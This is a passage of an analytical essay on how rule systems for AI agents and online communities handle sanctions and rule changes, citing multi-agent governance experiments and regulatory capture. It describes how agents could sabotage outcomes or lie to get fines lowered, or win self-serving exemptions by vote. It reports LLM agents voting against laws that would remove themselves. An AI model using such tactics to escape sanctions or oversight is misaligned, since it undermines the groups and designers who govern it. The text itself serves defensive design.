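4. It looks for the closest set of sanctions that should produce this change, based on estimates of what different agents would pay to break each norm.
5. It applies the new sanctions and starts again.

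The researchers tested six versions of the third step on simulated cars on a ring road, with one norm on speed and another on the distance between cars. Each norm had four possible sanctions, and the choice could differ between two traffic conditions, so there were 256 combinations. In the hardest of 12 experiments, only three combinations met the target. The best version found one of the three after about 12 revisions on average, while the others took between 20 and 52. A random search that never repeated a combination would need about 63, only slightly more than the weakest version.

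The simulated drivers had fixed preferences, which the software estimated correctly, and they did not try to influence the revisions. The experiments therefore don't show whether agents that know the procedure could steer it, though they plausibly could.

Suppose the file-sharing community wants most downloads to finish within a minute in at least 75% of hours. It meets this goal in 80% of hours when members obey the request limit and in 60% when they don't, so the software leaves the fine in place. Then a group of heavy users obeys the limit for a few weeks but deliberately ties up machines with slow transfers, and the 80% drops to 50%. Since this is below 60%, the software would rate exceeding the limit as better than obeying it and might cut the fine to zero.

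The damage could outlast the sabotage, because the software retries a combination that failed under the same conditions only after it has run out of alternatives. If the designer relies on agents to report what they would pay to break a norm, they could also lie. Continued violations would eventually expose the lie, but only after some wasted revisions. A designer could make both tactics less useful by setting a minimum fine and retesting old combinations at random times.

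### How AI agents vote on their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five AI agents governed a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive. The agents could write laws as short computer programs, which ran every round once a majority approved them. Before each vote, software tested the law on a copy of the fishery and rejected it if, for example, it created money from nothing. A law could remove a member.

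When fish were plentiful, no one starved during the 12 rounds in 75% of runs for groups with this power, compared with 52.5% for groups without it. The difference is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. In the harshest setting, where the lake could eventually feed only four agents, no one starved in 2.5% of runs with the power and 0% without it.

The agents often proposed laws that would have reduced the demand for fish, then voted them down. Laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 16.9% of proposals across the three settings, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Agents also opposed their own laws when they would be the ones removed. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for removal laws it had proposed 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but 3% of the time when it named the proposer.

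Timing affected the vote more than the law's content did. Rehm varied when the same removal law would take effect. It won 8% of votes when the preview named an immediate victim and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round. The gap remained when voters were shown the full program, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

These laws removed members to save the others, not to punish a violation, so they are indirect evidence about escaping sanctions. Still, they suggest how an agent could get an exemption through a vote. In the file-sharing community, an agent could propose exempting members with more than 1,000 files from the request limit while nobody has that many. A preview of the law's current effects would show no change, so the community would also need to test the law on likely future situations.

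In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared AI agents that wrote their own constitution with agents under a fixed one. Groups of six agents played a public goods game, a resource-gathering game on a grid and a trading game. In the self-governing groups, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten turns, and the group decided on them by majority vote. The other groups followed a constitution that a computer search had found in advance.

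The search produced a rule for the public goods game that told agents to spend a token punishing anyone who did not contribute fully. In 30 self-governing runs, no group proposed such a rule. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that sanction their own members.

That conclusion is too strong, because one of the paper's examples of a rule the agents made is a 5% penalty for contributing too little. The penalty is weak, though. In a group of six, a player who withheld the required seven tokens would gain 5.25, while 5% of the player's ten-token allowance is only 0.5. People do not seem to share this reluctance to sanction, since most players in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment ended up in the group with sanctions, although they chose by moving between groups and not by voting on rules.

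### Who bothers to change the rules?

A small group that gains a lot from a rule change can prevail over a large group that loses more in total. Suppose the heavy user gains 20 from each overload and 60 other members each lose 0.5. Over eight overloads, the heavy user gains 160 and the others lose 240 in total, but only 4 each. If studying and voting on the proposed change takes effort worth 5, a selfish member will not take part.

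Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains this kind of influence over the body that regulates it. A well-known case is the Minerals Management Service, an American agency that regulated the safety of offshore drilling while collecting the government's royalties from it. The agency had a reason not to slow drilling down, because more drilling meant more revenue. Its safety rules drew heavily on standards that the oil industry's trade association had written. In 2008, government investigators reported that some of the agency's royalty staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split the agency so that different bodies handled revenue and safety.

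The case does not show how much each of these influences contributed to the disaster. But a company can benefit from favorable rules without bribing anyone to ignore a violation, and an audit that only checks compliance with those rules would miss the problem.

Established members can also take control of an online community. Boella and colleagues quote a description of the Digital City, an early virtual community, in which active users took over parts of the space and behaved as a closed group towards newcomers. New members have to follow rules they had no part in making, and the people who could change those rules may benefit from keeping them.

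### Making the rules harder to change

The American government's remedy was to separate conflicting roles. A file-sharing community could similarly bar heavy users from voting on the request limit, but most members both download and supply files, so almost everyone has an interest in the result. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents. According to Rehm, the paper reports no completed evaluation. *AgentCity* points out that an earlier test of voting methods for language models used only agents that voted sincerely, so it did not cover strategic voting or hostile blocs.

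Requiring a larger majority makes capture harder. In a community of 100, a bloc of 55 can repeal the request limit by simple majority, but not if repeal needs 70 votes. The same requirement lets 31 members protect a bad rule that benefits them. It favours whichever rule came first, so its value depends on the process that produced the original rules. Inactive members make the requirement stricter. If a tenth of the members never vote, repeal needs about 78% of those who do.

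A delay between the vote and the change gives opponents time to organise and makes rule changes useless to agents that will soon leave. It also slows down repairs. If the community loses 10 units a day because of a faulty rule, it loses 300 units during a 30-day delay.

A ban on retroactive changes means that the community judges each act by the rules in force when it happened, so a violator can't cancel fines it has already incurred. The ban must also cover the size of the fine and the choice of monitor. Otherwise, a violator could keep the old norm but lower the fine or appoint a friend as monitor. Many criminal codes make an exception when a penalty is reduced before sentencing, and give the offender the lighter one. This is humane when the old penalty was too harsh, but where violators can vote on penalties, it would let them reduce their own punishment.

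The operator of a system may need the same restraint. Boella and colleagues describe how nearly 200 players of Sony's online game EverQuest joined forces against a monster that the company had meant to be unkillable. When they were close to winning, Sony stepped in and saved it. Sony let the players win the next day, but the intervention had damaged their trust in the company.

These defences don't distinguish self-serving changes from necessary ones, so they slow down both. Niranjani and colleagues measured how much this can reduce a group's performance. They scored groups on a combination of productivity, survival and harm, with a practical maximum of about 0.6. In the original public goods game, where the pool grew by half before the players shared it, groups under the fixed constitution scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for self-governing groups and about 0.33 for groups with no constitution.

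Niranjani and colleagues then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. Contributing now destroyed value, but the fixed constitution still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who did not. Groups under it scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for self-governing groups and 0.51 for groups without a constitution. They suggest starting with rules found by a search and letting agents amend them as conditions change. They have not tested this combination, and it would still have to stop agents from repealing the punishments that made the original rules work.
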